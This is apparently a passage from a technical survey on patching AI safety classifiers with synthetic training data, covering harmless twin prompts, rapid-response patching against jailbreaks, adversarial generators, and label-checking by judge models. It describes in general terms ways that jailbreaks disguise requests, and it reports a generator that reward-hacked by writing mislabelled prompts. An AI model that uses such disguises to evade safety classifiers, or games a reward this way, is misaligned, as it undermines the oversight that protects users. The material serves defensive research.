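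Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of the data of different sizes, and performance improved substantially as the subsets grew. Adding more kinds of rewording generally helped too. These results don't establish a minimum size for a patch.

Attacks generated by automated red-teaming improved the prototype, but the developers left them out for the classifiers behind the 95% figure. The supposedly harmless examples from the process were so close to the forbidden list that they made the labels unreliable. The developers recommend checking that a generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model before training on it, and warn that poor attacks can make a classifier worse. This advice is preliminary, and they note that they have not tested all of it in controlled experiments.

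Classifiers also did better when they were built from a model trained only to predict text than when they were built from the same model after safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training trains a model to treat certain content as harmful, such as all talk of explosives, and that this conflicts with a narrower policy.

### A harmless twin for each harmful subject

Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* extends Anthropic's method from one field to 29 areas of harm, including fraud, weapons and harassment. It also replaces general permitted topics with much more specific ones. For each narrow harmful subcategory, its constitution lists the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.

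The generator then writes two prompts together: a harmful one and a harmless twin with the same topic, tone and sensitive vocabulary. Only the intent differs. For example:

- *Harmful:* "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's shed without leaving scratches?"
- *Harmless:* "What scratches do police look for when someone has picked the lock on a shed?"

The naive Bayes formula used for "all immigrants" also gives the effect on a keyword shortcut. Harmful texts make up 35% of HaloGuard's data. Suppose "lock" appears in 300 of them and in 10 harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by (300/10) / (35/65) ≈ 56. After the developer adds 300 harmless twins, the factor falls to (300/310) / (35/65) ≈ 1.8, ignoring the small change in the overall share of harmful texts, so "lock" is now only weak evidence of harm. The other words that the two texts share also lose their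 weight, as in the edited film reviews.

Adding one harmless twin per harmful text only makes the counts equal, so the factor stays above 1. *HaloGuard 1.0* partly makes up for this with about 603,000 extra harmless texts on sensitive subjects, compared with 441,000 harmful texts.

Another 216,000 harmless texts cover everyday subjects. The developers distinguish between two kinds of false alarm. In the first, a harmless prompt resembles a forbidden one. In the second, the prompt has nothing to do with any forbidden subject but has an aggressive tone or odd formatting. Twins help with the first kind, and a broad sample of everyday requests helps with the second.

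HaloGuard's twins match each other less closely than the contrast pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected. Their workers changed as few words as possible, whereas HaloGuard's generator writes a new prompt that a real user might send. The harmless twin takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. The constitution supplies real statutes, cases or agencies for the twin to mention, and rules out any practical instructions. Roughly 3% of these references were wrong when checked during development.

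The classifier could learn to use the nine angles as shortcuts. If "police" and "history" appear mainly in harmless texts, it may learn to treat any prompt containing them as harmless, and a user could get a harmful request through by calling it historical research. To prevent this, the developers instructed the generator not to treat a harmful request as harmless just because it is set in the past or in a story. They also applied the same disguises and formats, such as role-play and computer code, to both examples in a pair.

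To vary the texts further, *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a grid instead of drawing ingredients at random, as OpenAI did. A prompt can be a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical question. It can ask for an overview, steps or technical detail, in the form of prose, a list or questions and answers. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations for each subcategory that uses the full grid. A program can count the examples for each combination and generate more where there are too few, whereas random drawing leaves such gaps to chance.

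### Copying the style of real prompts

Language models tend to write cleaner, more complete and more explicit sentences than real users do, so a classifier trained on generated text may do well on other generated text but misjudge a real message such as "lock stuck shed how open". A worse risk arises when the harmful examples are synthetic and most of the harmless ones are real, because the classifier can learn to treat the generator's style as a sign of harm.

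*HaloGuard 1.0* counters this with style anchoring, which gives the generator a real prompt each time and has it imitate that prompt's length, tone and wording. Both twins imitate the same real prompt, so their style doesn't reveal the label.

The developers also found that the generator tended to write longer texts than they had requested. They compensated by requesting shorter texts more often and by preventing very short prompts from being expanded. A second rewriting step made some of the texts sound less like a language model had written them.

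The argument for twins and style anchoring is convincing, but the evidence for both is indirect. In the main results, the finished classifiers have higher average scores than other developers' classifiers. These results do not include a version trained without twins or without anchoring. The finished classifiers also differ from the others in base model, policy and amount of data, any of which could explain the better scores.

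Some of the real prompts come from the training portions of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuard, and four of the developers' seven benchmarks are the test portions of the same datasets. The developers did not train on the test texts, but a classifier that has seen many prompts in the style of a dataset may do better on that dataset without doing better on real traffic.

### Pairs from many generators

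Developers can hide the patterns in a generator's output by imitating real prompts, or by using so many generators that no single pattern is common. *SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes the second approach in classifiers from Ant Group that protect AI agents, which are programs that can run commands and use other software. The classifiers screen for requests that would make an agent do things such as reveal passwords or delete files.

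The team divided these risks into 185 narrow variants, 160 for requests and 25 for agents' answers. It then generated pairs in two rounds:

1. Each of 74 open language models received the definition of each variant and wrote pairs consisting of a risky text and a hard negative, an acceptable text that closely resembles it. For requests, this took up to 74 × 160 = 11,840 prompts.
2. The team picked at most one risky text for each combination of model and variant, and showed these texts to the models as examples for more pairs. It kept about 1,000 texts per variant, spread evenly across the models.

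The first round is zero-shot and the second is few-shot with synthetic examples, so the team can work on risks for which it has no real data. A mistake in the first round can spread to the second, so a separate model checks the labels after each round.

Developers normally delete near-duplicates from generated data, but a good hard negative is almost a duplicate of the risky text it is paired with. To keep these pairs intact, the SingGuard Team searched for duplicates only among texts with the same label. Searching the whole collection at once could delete one text from many of the pairs, and the most similar pairs would be the most vulnerable.

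For the fast version of the classifier, the team trained a separate small component for each of seven broad kinds of risk. Each component's negative examples include hard negatives, texts that pose other kinds of risk, and ordinary harmless texts. The team used at most three negative examples for every example of the target risk. Anthropic's permitted list has a similar mixture, with topics such as counterfeiting and baking.

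It is uncertain how much the 74 generators contribute, since mixing generators gave uneven results in Checkervarty's experiments. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports F1 scores of at least 94% on its own benchmarks, but the team generated those benchmarks and the training data with almost the same process, using different prompts. The more informative figure is its best model's score of 91.3% on requests adapted from five public datasets. The ablations that the team emphasises show how easily a developer can add a component for a new risk, but they do not isolate the effect of the pairs.

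A control like the one Dixon and colleagues used would show whether the pairing caused the improvement in *HaloGuard 1.0* and *SingGuard-NSFA*. The developers would replace the harmless half of each pair with an unrelated harmless text, keep the number of examples the same, and train again. If the classifier then flagged more harmless prompts about locks or malware, the pairing would have caused the improvement. If the results stayed the same, the improvement would have come from the amount of harmless text, which is cheaper to produce.

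## From the failures found to similar ones not yet found

Suppose the newspaper's moderators find twelve threats that the classifier passed, all phrased as concern, such as "Your house has such big windows. I'd hate for something to happen to them." If they label the twelve comments as threats, add them to the training data and retrain, the classifier will probably catch those twelve. But it may do so by learning that "house" and "windows" together indicate a threat, and still pass "Lovely dog. Shame about the traffic on your road."

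The twelve threats are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody happened to notice. To catch the others, the developer has to guess why the classifier failed and write new texts that would make it fail for the same or a related reason. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compares this approach with simply relabelling the errors.

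### Guessing at the cause of an error

They studied high-confidence errors, in which a classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.65. If a score of 0.5 divides the two labels, a threat that scores 0.2 is a high-confidence error, because the classifier gives the "acceptable" label a probability of 0.8. A threat that scores 0.45 is an ordinary error, because that probability is only 0.55.

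The experiment tested two classifiers, BERT (110 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), on judging whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences meant the same, and whether a sentence answered a question. None of these tasks was about safety. To get more errors, the researchers altered the texts with two attack programs, one that swaps words for similar ones and one that changes single characters. They read 100 of the altered texts and found that the original label was still correct for all of them.

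The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect high-confidence errors on texts that the classifier did not train on.
2. Show a person or GPT-3.5 the original text and the altered one, and ask for a hypothesis about why the classifier failed.
3. Ask for a second hypothesis on the same topic, with a different cause.
4. Ask for a new labelled example that fits each hypothesis.
5. Add the examples to the training data and retrain.

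The new examples amounted to only 2% of the training data, which meant 73 for the sentence pairs, 500 for the film reviews and 2,095 for the questions. Half came from each kind of hypothesis. For the relabelling method, the researchers limited the number of errors they added to the same amount.

One of the film reviews called the director's use of stock footage "haphazard". An attack program changed the word to "thoughtless", and the classifier then confidently misclassified the review, although it was just as negative as before. The table summarises how a person and GPT-3.5 interpreted this error.

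| Step | Person | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | "Haphazard" can be deliberate, while "thoughtless" suggests unwillingness | The new adjective changes how skilled the director seems |
| Example from it | A review saying that the director "just didn't bother to try harder" | A review of a film whose stock footage "feels thoughtless" |
| Second hypothesis | A swapped word may have a slightly different meaning, such as "evil" for "bad" | Readers may disagree about whether "hypocrite" is a criticism |
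| Example from it | A review calling the computer effects "straight up evil" | A review whose hero is "a true hypocrite" |

The person's "evil" example is good because the word usually describes villains, so a classifier may not have learned that it can also describe bad effects. GPT-3.5's "hypocrite" example is weaker. The printed passage describes a character's flaws but leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film unclear, so it is hard to label.

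All four hypotheses are guesses. Ravuru and Srivastava tested their suspected patterns by removing them and scoring the text again, but this procedure creates a new example from each guess without testing the guess first. A wrong guess can still produce a useful example, so a successful patch does not show that the guess was right.

### People compared with GPT-3.5

Lippmann and colleagues report that examples written by GPT-3.5 cut high-confidence errors by about 22%, while examples written by people cut them by about 16%. Relabelling cut them by 11% for BERT and 7% for Llama 2. With the new examples, accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one percentage point of the original classifiers'.

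These averages pool the errors, so settings with more errors count more. The question task, which several participants misunderstood, accounted for 45% of the original errors. The next table instead gives equal weight to each of the twelve settings (three tasks, two classifiers, two attack programs).

| Task | Relabelling | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 6% | 28% | 44% |
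| Film reviews | 8% | 24% | 19% |
| Questions | 10% | 19% | 3% |
| All twelve settings | 8% | 23% | 22% |

By this measure, people and GPT-3.5 did about equally well. Without the question task, people did better, 31% to 26%. The case for guessing at causes also looks stronger, because much of relabelling's average comes from one setting, where it removed 27% of the errors. In the other eleven settings, it removed at most 13%.

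People's examples produced both the best and the worst results. Training BERT on them cut its errors on sentence pairs with swapped words from 952 to 418, while training it on GPT-3.5's examples cut them only to 851. But on questions with swapped words, training on people's examples raised BERT's errors from 1,923 to 2,028. A few participants also noticed things that the model missed. One saw that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference.

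Paying the 168 participants $12 an hour cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 produced the same number of hypotheses and examples for $46. At that price, a developer could generate many more examples than people could write, or pay people only for the kinds of error the model handles badly.

Some of the improvement probably comes from lower confidence in wrong answers rather than fewer wrong answers. An error that the classifier made with 70% confidence is no longer counted if its confidence falls to 60%, even though the label is still wrong, and confidence in wrong answers fell generally after retraining. The researchers also did not test the two kinds of hypothesis separately, or add 2% of ordinary synthetic examples as a control, so it is unclear how much the second, more speculative hypothesis contributed.

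All the models are also several generations old, as are those in *People Make Better Edits* (2023), which made the comparison on two tasks closer to moderation, detecting sexism and hate speech. Classifiers trained with contrast pairs written by people did better on texts from other sources than those trained with ChatGPT's pairs, although ChatGPT's were the best of the automatically generated pairs.

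Nobody seems to have run a like-for-like repeat with current models, which write far better than GPT-3.5 did. The nearest recent evidence comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff used to patch the company's safety classifier by annotating new examples by hand, retraining and inspecting the failures, which took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat. A pipeline that generates examples with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 now reaches the same F1 or better in 16 to 24 hours, only about two of which are human work. The comparison covers each process as a whole, including checking and training, so it does not show whose examples are better. It does suggest that, for this company, writing examples by hand is no longer worth the extra time.

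### From one attack to a thousand variants

Speed matters most when people are attacking a system, because working jailbreaks spread. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example from that class. They used six known jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a harmful request inside another task or leading up to it over several messages.

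For each strategy, a language model read one successful attack, summarised how it worked and wrote new attacks that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, which screened users' messages, on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks and an equal number of harmless messages. They set the threshold so that the system would refuse as often as before.

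In tests with the classifier in front of three chatbots, the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies fell by an average of 99.6%. For variants the classifier had not seen, the rate fell by 93.6%. An unseen variant might, for example, put the harmful request in a different kind of document or use a different code to disguise it.

The researchers also trained a version of the classifier on the observed attacks alone, repeated until the dataset was as large as the one with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Averaged over familiar and unseen variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against this version and about 1.3% of the time against the one trained with generated attacks. The datasets were the same size, so the ninefold difference comes from the variety of the training attacks. This is better evidence against relabelling alone than the film reviews, and it comes from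 a real safety classifier.

A patch that stays close to the wording of the attack may carry over less well to new variants. In a simpler defence, Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the observed attacks and their generated variants. These rules did nearly as well as the retrained classifier on familiar attacks, but their effectiveness fell much more than the classifier's on unseen variants.

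The quality of the generator mattered less than the number of variants. Moving from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, but not every increase in size helped. Some of the generated attacks failed to preserve the harmful request. One was meant to be a request for instructions to make a bomb, but it described a device that could warn a community of an emergency. Training the classifier on that text as an attack teaches it to flag a harmless request.

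The low refusal rate is less impressive than it looks. The harmless messages for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection whose creators had already filtered out inappropriate content. Peng and colleagues suggest that the classifier did well partly because it had learned what WildChat messages look like. The test also contained few of the sensitive but harmless questions that a patched classifier is most likely to block.

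Even a perfect version of this method would work only after somebody had noticed the first attack. That may be acceptable when each successful attack does little harm, but not when a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. Attackers who know how the developer responds might also design attacks that are hard to generalise from.

### How far a patch reaches

Every unseen variant in that experiment still belonged to one of the six strategies. Sangfor's records show how a patched classifier performs on other kinds of threats, because the company patched its classifier six times in a row and tested every version on all six threats.

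Each patch starts from at least 30 examples and a description of the threat, which the generators expand into about 4,000 texts, half of them harmless. The method depends on what is new about the threat:

- *A new disguise*, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. A language model works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, from a collection that covers ten categories of harm. The classifier therefore sees the disguise with both labels and with many subjects.
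- *A new subject*, such as help with illegal gambling. The generators imitate the examples while varying the details, from poker to baccarat, and write harmless texts on the same subject.

The table gives the F1 score, in per cent, for the five threats that came after the first. The middle column shows how much the patches for other threats had helped.

| Threat | Original classifier | Just before its own patch | After its own patch |
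|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play disguises | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Disguises in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Patches for other threats raised the scores by 3 to 11 points, and a threat's own patch raised them by another 11 to 74. Most of the gap remained even after four or five earlier patches, which for the mathematical symbols included two for other disguises. A developer therefore cannot count on a patch for one kind of failure to fix another. Checkervarty similarly found that training on one kind of instruction failure helped little with some of the others.

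The patches did generalise to other attacks of the same kind. Ming and colleagues also tested the final classifier on attacks they reproduced from three published methods, one for each type of disguise. It scored between 92% and 97%, although none of these attacks was in its training data. The company chose the six threats and ran the tests itself, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

The pipeline patched 14 of 15 new threats in about two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The pipeline failed on it twice because the generators wrote that language badly, and the staff had to take over. The generator's ability limits how varied a patch made this way can be.

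It also needs someone to discover the new kind of threat. To help, the pipeline measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. It keeps the conversations that are farther from their neighbours than 99% of the training texts are from theirs. Once at least 30 of these are similar to each other, it sends them as a group to the staff, who decide whether they are a new kind of harm or of harmless traffic.

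An automatic detector can fail in the same way as the classifier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. In Sangfor's comparison, its detector never flagged either kind of misinformation as unfamiliar, because the texts looked like ordinary messages. The classifier scored only 19% on misinformation about territory.

### Training the generator to fool the classifier

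A developer can train a generator to produce new failures instead of waiting for them. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) generates prompts that resemble jailbreaks before anyone has used them, though it trains a chatbot to refuse such prompts and does not patch a separate classifier. Other researchers reward the generator when the classifier makes a mistake, much as Dinan and colleagues gave points to crowd workers who fooled their classifier.

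*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a version for languages with few labelled examples. The generator rewrites a labelled text in the target language, and the new text keeps the original label. Training makes the generator more likely to write texts like the ones the classifier gets wrong. The classifier then trains on those texts, and the cycle repeats. The method relies on the generator preserving the meaning. If a harmful text becomes harmless in translation, it still has the harmful label, so a classifier that correctly calls it harmless is marked wrong.

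An experiment at Apple shows how serious this problem can be. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, trained a small classifier, with 300 million parameters, on three public datasets. They then used two methods to make a generator write 10,000 difficult prompts for further training:

- *Imitation.* They ranked the training prompts by how badly the classifier did on them and discarded the worst 20%, which were likely to include labelling mistakes. From the rest, they took the prompts that were harder than average and fine-tuned the generator on them.
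- *Reward.* They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was the classifier's loss, −log(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the generator was supposed to produce.

The table shows the classifier's results on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot.

| Generated prompts added | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
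| From imitation | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| From reward, one round | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| From reward, two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Imitation improved AUPRC, and the more elaborate method did not improve it further. After a second round of the elaborate method, the classifier had lower AUPRC and F1 than it had with no generated prompts. F1 fell in every case. Because F1 depends on the threshold, part of the fall may come from scores that moved up or down together while their ranking improved.

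When the researchers read the generated prompts, they found that the generator had learned to write harmful prompts when it should have written harmless ones, and the reverse. The reward formula encourages this. Suppose the generator has to write a harmless prompt. If it writes a difficult one that the classifier gives only a 30% chance of being harmless, the reward is −log(0.3) ≈ 1.2. If it writes an openly harmful prompt that the classifier gives a 1% chance of being harmless, the reward is −log(0.01) ≈ 4.6. The second reward is almost four times as large, even though the classifier's output is correct. The harmful prompt then enters the training data with the label "harmless".

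With less tightly constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator also soon stopped writing prompts and produced strings of symbols or repeated the same few sentences. Ilin and colleagues advise starting with a well-trained classifier, because a generator can exploit a weak one with trivial texts.

A reward for fooling the classifier therefore needs a separate check on the label, such as the second model that judged the attacks in Checkervarty's experiments. *Fence* (2026) avoids the conflict by giving the generator a different opponent, a language model that tries to tell generated texts from real ones. This model explains each verdict, and another component uses the explanations to improve the generator's instructions. The method doesn't reward texts with the wrong label, but it doesn't specifically steer the generator toward the classifier's blind spots either.

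Training against a learned attacker has looked more promising for chatbots. *CHASE* (2026) reports that a chatbot trained this way resisted a wider range of attacks than one trained on examples from a single existing attack method. The average success rate of attacks fell by 76% after three rounds, though each round reduced it by less than the one before. A judge can check an attack on a chatbot by reading the chatbot's answer, but a training text for a classifier comes with no such answer, so the developer has to establish its correct label in some other way.

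## Checking labels and quality before training

A language model asked for an acceptable comment sometimes writes a hateful one, and if nobody notices, the comment enters the training data labeled "safe". Such mistakes do more damage in a patch than elsewhere, because a patch often supplies most of the examples of its kind. In the earlier calculation for "all immigrants", the developer added 149 texts meant to be safe to a training set that had 17 hateful texts with the phrase. If 10% of the new texts are in fact hateful, almost half of the hateful texts with the phrase (about 15 of 32) are labeled "safe", and the classifier may learn to pass threats against immigrants. These mistakes would be hard to notice in an error rate for the whole dataset, because 15 wrong labels are only 0.15% of 10,000 texts.

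A generator's mistakes also tend to resemble each other. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) separates random label flips from noise that depends on the text, the kind that annotators and judge models produce. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so the correct labels can outweigh them. But if a generator labels every quoted insult as harmless, even when the writer agrees with it, each such example teaches the classifier the same wrong rule.

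### OpenAI's unchecked examples

Markov and colleagues tested whether adding a large amount of generated text would improve their classifier if nobody checked the labels. They generated twice as many examples as were in their labelled training set. They gave each generated example the label requested in the prompt if it was zero-shot, or the label of the prompt's examples if it was few-shot. Mixing these texts into the training data made the classifier worse.

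Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but Markov and colleagues point out that many of them started with only a handful of labelled examples, while OpenAI already had a large, high-quality set. Both results can be right. Suppose 85% of generated labels are correct. If a developer has only 20 real threats, too few to show a classifier what threats look like, 2,000 generated ones can help even if 300 of them are wrong. A developer with 50,000 labelled texts, 97% of them correct, has much less to gain from 100,000 generated texts, and adding them lowers the share of correct labels to 89%.

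Markov and colleagues suspect that the noise confused the model, but they did not train a version on the same texts with corrected labels. The generated texts made up two thirds of the combined data, so their style or lack of variety may also have hurt performance. OpenAI got better results when it added few-shot texts for rare subcategories that annotators had labelled, which improved performance noticeably. These texts also targeted a known gap, so human labelling may not explain the whole difference.

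### What to check in each text

In programming and mathematics, software can check much of the generated data. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes projects that run generated code in an interpreter or test the steps of a geometry proof with a deduction engine. No program can prove that a sentence is hateful, so developers of safety classifiers combine several partial checks.

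The most important check is whether each text has the right label. In the pipeline behind *HaloGuard 1.0*, a judge model compares each text with the constitution and rewrites any that doesn't match its specification. The judge can't decode texts in formats such as Base64, so the pipeline doesn't check them this way. A developer can avoid that gap by checking the plain text before a program encodes it. The pipeline also asks a model to justify each label, and flags the text if the model can't.

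Astroware AI's pipeline, like Anthropic's, has to remove the generator's refusals. Searching for typical refusal phrases catches the obvious cases in English, but HaloGuard's search missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labeled as harmless.

The developers then switched to comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

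cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The program compares each new text with 16 standard refusals and discards it if the highest similarity exceeds 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine texts between 0.40 and 0.61. The threshold is near the middle of the gap, so the test should tolerate some variation in languages the developers did not try.

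Harmless examples can also turn into real instructions. If the generator adds "and how would someone avoid leaving them?" to the earlier question about lock-picking scratches, the text asks for help with a burglary but still has the label "harmless". *HaloGuard 1.0* rejects or rewrites such texts. Other harmless examples, such as "What do police do?", are so general that they no longer resemble the forbidden one. They have the correct label but teach the classifier little about the boundary between harmless and forbidden text.

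Duplicates make a patch less varied than its size suggests, and they multiply mistakes, because ten copies of one mislabelled text add ten wrong labels. It therefore makes sense to remove them before checking labels. The program that finds duplicates should compare only texts with the same label, as with the SingGuard Team's pairs.

Weak generators sometimes repeat themselves instead of finishing a sentence. HaloGuard's filter drops a text if the number of distinct words is less than 40% of the total, or if any two-word sequence appears four or more times. It skips texts of fewer than eight words, where a little repetition is normal. In a pilot, it caught all the repetitive texts the developers had observed and wrongly dropped no texts in Tamil, Czech or Greek.

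As a remaining check, a developer can compare the average length, punctuation and spelling mistakes of the texts with each label. Translation is especially likely to introduce differences in style because language models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose. HaloGuard's translator has to record the tone of the original before translating, so reviewers can check the translation against it. A final search removes leftovers such as "N/A" and texts in which the model translated its own instructions.

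After these steps, the developer needs to count the labels again. Translation models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful texts in each language, and they refused harmless texts much less often. If a patch starts with 1,000 texts of each label and loses 20% of the harmful ones, it ends up with 800 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* does not compare classifiers trained with and without these checks, so it's unclear which matter most. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns that overly strict tests can discard useful examples, and that the checker's ability limits the quality of the data. If a judge rejected every text it found difficult, a safety patch would contain only easy texts, which the classifier probably gets right already.

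### Human reviewers and single judges

People can apply a policy to cases its authors did not foresee, but their labels can be wrong. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 apparent errors by its HaloGuard classifiers against its own policy and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Among prompts labeled harmful that the classifier passed, the figure was 77%. One of these prompts was a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you". Reviewers of a patch therefore need the policy that the classifier will enforce. Preferably, they shouldn't see the intended label, because it could influence their verdict.

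A judge model is cheaper and can read every text. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares the verdicts of one small model, GPT-5-Nano, with human labels on two safety datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 91.9% | 0.838 |
| WildGuardMix | 11,708 | 93.0% | 0.766 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the judge and the human labels agree on a share A of the texts, and chance alone would produce a share C, then

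kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. From the figures in the table, C is about 50% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 70% for WildGuardMix, so WildGuardMix has higher agreement but a lower kappa.

The model performs well for its size, but it disagreed with the human labels on 7 to 8% of texts. At that rate, a judge would mislabel 10 to 12 of the 149 texts about immigrants. The rate may well be higher in a patch, since these datasets contain many easy texts and a patch consists mainly of hard ones.

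Some developers therefore use judges to decide which labels people should examine. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier trained on public datasets, keeps a text if a model's label matches the original one. It reserves repeated voting and expert review for the rest. This saves a lot of work, but if the model makes the same mistake as the original label, the wrong label enters the training data without further review.

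### Several models that debate the label

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, describe a system in which models argue about each label before accepting it. The two researchers, from the company Plurai, wanted to train a classifier for any written policy without labelled examples. They start with a description of the policy and a few unlabelled texts, and then proceed as follows:

1. A language model lists the ways in which texts can vary under the policy. For a rule against revealing where employees are, one variation is a text that gives the coordinates of a landmark instead.
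2. A program picks a variation and a label at random. The generator writes a borderline text to match and explains why the label fits.
3. A model called the Advocate argues for the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges then give their verdicts. One has instructions to favour recall, and the other to be strict and favour precision.
4. If both judges choose the intended label, the system accepts the text. Otherwise they read each other's arguments and vote once more.
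5. If the text fails again, the generator rewrites it in response to the judges' objections. The system discards a text that still fails after a set number of rewrites.

In one case, the generator had to write a customer-service chat that did not reveal any employee's coordinates, but it wrote one in which the agent listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label in both rounds, and the rewritten chat gave the locations of two service centres instead.

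Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini as generator and judge to produce 1,000 training texts for each of four tasks, then fine-tuned smaller models on these texts. The table shows accuracy on test sets labelled by people.

| Task | GPT-4.1-nano, before training | GPT-4.1-nano, after training | GPT-5-mini, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot handles repeated messages correctly | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
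| Chatbot keeps employees' coordinates private | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Plan follows its instructions | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Text contains health advice | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The small model matched or beat the larger model that had written and checked its training data. Writing a text to fit a label may be easier than labelling an existing text, and the system also drops texts the judges can't agree on.

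To measure the effect of checking, Mazza and Levi trained a classifier on generated texts that had not been checked. Its accuracy on texts labelled by people was 0.58, compared with 0.85 when the training texts had gone through the debate. A third classifier, trained on texts that a single model had written, criticised and revised by itself, reached 0.53. Mazza and Levi think that a model without an opponent tends to confirm its first judgment.

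The difference between 0.58 and 0.85 is strong evidence that some form of checking helped, but weaker evidence that debate itself did. The full system also rewrites rejected texts, so the gain includes the effect of better examples. The experiments did not include a single judge reading each text once, or two judges voting without an Advocate. A single judge might well have caught the chat about the technicians.

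Debate can also change verdicts for no good reason. In one recorded case, the judges disagreed in the first round, then each switched to the other's position, so they still disagreed. Since the Advocate always defends the intended label, a persuasive but wrong argument from it can only help a bad text get accepted. The four tasks are narrower than most safety policies, and none covers hate speech or dangerous requests.

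### Errors that generators and judges share

Every model in BARRED's debate was a copy of GPT-5-mini, so if the generator fails to recognize an innocent-looking word as a coded insult, the judges probably fail to recognize it too. Suppose 15 of the 149 labels are wrong and a judge normally catches 90% of wrong labels. One or two wrong labels remain if the judge's errors are unrelated to the generator's, but about eight remain if half of the wrong labels come from errors the judge shares, because it misses all of those.

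Adding judge models helps much less if they make the same mistakes. A common rule is to keep a text when at least two of three models agree with its label. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) uses this rule to build safety test data. If each model independently accepted 10% of wrong labels, two or more would accept only 2.8% of them. But if all three always made the same mistakes, they would still accept 10%.

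Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far real panels fall short of independence. The judges had to choose the better of two answers, and the researchers calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated. With k judges and an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, r was 0.56 on a general benchmark, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. No number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8.

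The result was almost the same on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. These three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote only 68% of the time. Using different companies' models did little to reduce the correlation. Combining six leading models with five small open ones worked better, raising the panel's effective number of independent judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general benchmark, however, the three leading models alone did slightly better than the mixed panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

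Even a unanimous vote can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right on 99.99%. The best single model also matched or beat the panel on all three datasets of this kind. These tasks are not about safety and most of the models are older, but the errors of the newer models in Hossain and colleagues' study were more closely correlated.

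A second judge from another company is therefore a weak safeguard for a patch by itself. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. That set should include texts like the ones in the patch, since a judge that does well on ordinary hate speech may still mislabel quoted insults.

### Choosing an audit sample

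A person can read all 149 texts about immigrants in an afternoon. For a patch of 4,000, the developer can have people label a random sample and estimate the error rate from it. If the true rate is about p, the sample size needed for a margin of error m with 95% confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Estimating an error rate of around 10% with a margin of five percentage points requires about 138 texts (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). A margin of three points requires about 384.

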